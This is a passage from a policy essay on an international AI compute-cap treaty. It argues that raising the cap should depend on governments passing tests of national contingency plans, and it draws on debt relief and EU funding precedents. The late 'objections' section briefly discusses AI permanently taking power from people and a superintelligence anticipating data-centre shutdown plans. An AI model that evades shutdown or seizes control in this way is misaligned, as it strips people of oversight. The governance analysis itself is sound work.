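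Each country's debt relief depended on its own strategy, so Senegal could not delay Uganda's relief. An AI agreement could copy this by raising the cap only for states that had filed. But companies would then train their models in whichever country had the higher cap. If the United States filed before China, the agreement would also widen the American lead, which could push China toward leaving. A shared cap is safer, even though it gives hold-outs some power to block an increase.

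### A minimum standard

Before receiving money from the European Union's 2014–2020 regional funds, member states had to meet requirements on subjects such as energy efficiency and education reform. The European Commission (2017) called these conditions a powerful incentive for reforms that governments would otherwise have delayed or perhaps never made. The European Court of Auditors' *Ex-ante conditionalities and performance reserve in cohesion* (2017), however, describes them as "innovative but not yet effective". The Commission was judging its own scheme, so the auditors' opinion deserves more weight. For the period after 2020, the Court recommended clear criteria with measurable targets, and said that states should have to keep meeting the conditions for the whole funding period.

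For AI plans, the minimum standard should be a few pass-or-fail tests. The duty officer must answer at night, a data centre must disconnect a test machine when ordered, and the benefits office must pay 100,000 invented claims within 30 days. The agreement has to set the 30-day limit, because a state could otherwise choose an easy one. Lorvia, the invented country in the sample report, would pass the payment test with five days to spare, but it would fail the shutdown test until it settled who can give orders to its data centre.

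Holding plans to a real standard makes delays more likely. If each plan that arrives on time has a 90% chance of passing at the first attempt, the chance of having 28 acceptable plans at the deadline falls from 99% to 66%. States should therefore be able to repeat a failed test within a few weeks, and the review body should help those that fail for lack of money.

### Loosening in stages

The debt relief scheme also had stages. A country could get some relief after writing a short interim strategy. To make the relief permanent, it usually had to complete a full strategy and carry it out satisfactorily for a year. The IMF's *Debt Relief under the Heavily Indebted Poor Countries (HIPC) Initiative* explains that the timing of the final stage depended on how quickly the country made progress. The first six countries took between 3 and 28 months to get from the first stage to the last, according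 to Hansard (2002), the record of the British parliament.

IMF and World Bank staff thought that countries receiving generous interim relief had no need to rush their full strategies. Chad, the Gambia, Mauritania and Niger got less at first, so they had more reason to hurry. On this evidence, the first increase in an AI cap should be large enough to be worth having. But lenders can stop interim relief if a government neglects its strategy. Nobody can untrain a model, and copies of it may already be all over the world.

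Finke envisions gradual increases but does not say how large they should be. Algorithmic progress gives a sense of scale. If training efficiency triples each year, doubling the cap allows AI that would otherwise have arrived about eight months later. Raising it tenfold brings AI forward by about two years. Doubling therefore looks like a reasonable first step, and the stages might be:

| Stage | Condition on plans | Condition on AI safety | Change in the cap |
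|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Enough states pass the minimum standard | Experts approve training at the higher cap | Doubles |
| 2 | States complete a year of promised preparations and an unannounced exercise | The new models pass the experts' tests | Doubles again |
| 3 | States fix the faults from the exercise | The newest models pass too | Signatories decide |

If states let their preparations lapse, the next increase in the limits should wait. This would give the agreement something close to the auditors' continuing conditions without anyone having to withdraw models already in use.

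### A separate rule for the leading states

A 28-of-33 rule would allow the cap to rise without a plan from the United States or China, even though the AI most likely to cause trouble in other countries will probably come from one of them. The agreement should require plans from both and from at least 26 of the other 31 states. If the United States and China each have a 95% chance of filing on time, both would do so in about 90% of cases.

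This rule gives Washington and Beijing each a veto. They would probably insist on one anyway, and the MIRI draft already lets either block a change to the cap. Finke suggests a similar variation, in which the agreement names a subset of signatories whose consent is enough to move to the next phase. Smaller states could reasonably object that their workers will lose jobs to AI built elsewhere. Under the 26-of-31 rule, six of them together could still block an increase, but one alone could not.

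### Where plans fit into Finke's recommendation

Finke does not recommend using any of these conditions from the start. The agreement would first run for five years, while a new organisation worked out which conditions to propose. If the parties could not agree on them by then, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. Finke models this on the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, but would have the limits in force during the research because AI moves much faster than ozone depletion.

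This arrangement changes which governments gain from holding out. Under a reporting condition, the cap stays in place if a state does nothing, which suits governments that like the limits. After Finke's five years, the agreement seems to end unless the parties agree to continue, so a government that opposes the limits could end them by refusing every proposal.

National plans should be a standing duty from the first year of the agreement. The organisation could then study several years of reports and two rounds of reviews before proposing conditions. It would know which tests governments find difficult and whether test results predict how governments perform in exercises. If it asked for plans only in the fifth year, it would probably get hurried documents like those produced for debt relief.

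Finke would also let a signatory withdraw after extraordinary events, with four months' notice. The main worry is that a state outside the treaty suddenly gets enough chips to catch up. Builders have completed a frontier data centre in about four months, so a longer notice period could let that state catch up before the signatories were free to respond. The MIRI draft requires twelve months' notice, during which the departing state must hand over its large chip clusters or make them permanently unusable.

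Four months is far too short to prepare most of a domestic plan. The payment for displaced workers in the earlier example needed thirty months. Every signatory should therefore plan for the agreement to end at four months' notice, and have the slow parts of its response in place before any party announces it is leaving.

### Checking a cap and checking a plan

When Anthropic called for a pause in June 2026, it said that companies in several countries, above all the United States and China, would have to stop together under rules that everyone could verify (CNA's *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* (2026)). Verifying such rules is very different from reviewing contingency plans. To verify a cap, inspectors have to show that nobody is running a forbidden training run anywhere, including at sites they don't know about. When they review a plan, they already know which offices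 to check, such as the benefits office, and the government wants to show them that those offices work.

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) describes the basic approach to a cap. The agreement sets the amount of compute above which a violation becomes possible, and inspectors must verify that nobody uses compute above that amount to break the rules. Scher and colleagues would find the chips through sales records, satellite images, electricity use and interviews with people such as cooling technicians. One H100 chip uses about 700 watts, so 10,000 of them need about 7 megawatts before cooling.

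A benefits office also changes slowly enough for a yearly check, while an AI training run can be over in days. At the speed assumed in the MIRI draft, 10,000 H100 chips could reach the cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 28 hours, so an inspector who visited once a month could easily miss the whole run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that states could begin physical inspections now, but that inspections take a lot of labour and cannot monitor chips continuously. A cap therefore also needs equipment that monitors the chips between visits.

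The mistakes also have different consequences. If inspectors miss a forbidden training run, a dangerous model may already exist by the time they find out, whereas reviewers who overrate a plan can often correct the mistake at the next exercise, provided the emergency doesn't come first. The review body should not offset one result against the other, so excellent unemployment benefits would not entitle a country to train above the cap.

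### Objections from both sides

People who fear losing control of AI may think this condition addresses the wrong risks. Scher and colleagues expect that humanity could probably survive economic upheaval, wars and misuse of AI, terrible as they might be, but not AI that permanently takes power away from people. They also doubt that better defences would be enough. Some attacks, perhaps including those with biological weapons, may always be easier to carry out than to stop. Even where defences eventually succeed, attackers may first have a period when they can use AI to break into systems that nobody has yet secured.

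A plan for shutting down data centres would do little against a superintelligence that expected it, so national plans should never be enough by themselves to raise the cap. A complete set of reports could also create political pressure to raise it, even if the technical problems were no closer to a solution. Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short. If the experts then refused to approve an increase, governments that had spent those years preparing would find that hard to accept. The agreement should therefore state from the beginning that the experts may refuse an increase even after every plan has passed.

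Supporters of faster development make the opposite complaint, that paperwork should not hold up useful technology. Debt relief provoked the same argument. Some governments and campaigners wanted to separate relief from the strategies so that poor countries would not have to wait. Others feared the relief would then be wasted and governments would have less reason to finish their strategies. The IMF and World Bank kept the requirement but allowed some flexibility in individual cases.

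Waiting could be expensive. If a higher cap added 0.5% to American output of about $30 trillion a year, a three-month delay would cost the United States nearly $38 billion. Some of the industry would accept a delay for the sake of safety. In September 2026 leading AI executives said they wanted to slow development, although competition, geopolitics and the American government's reluctance stood in the way (Geo News' *Is it possible to slow down the development of AI?* (2026)). But a delay caused by one ministry's unfinished form would improve safety very little.

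Governments can avoid most of that delay by writing their plans while researchers are still working on the safety tests. If the plans are due a year before the cap could first rise, states have time to repeat failed tests and the review body has time to deal with hold-outs. A government that still has no acceptable plan after that year has shown that it isn't ready. If that government is the United States or China, the cap should not rise until it has one.
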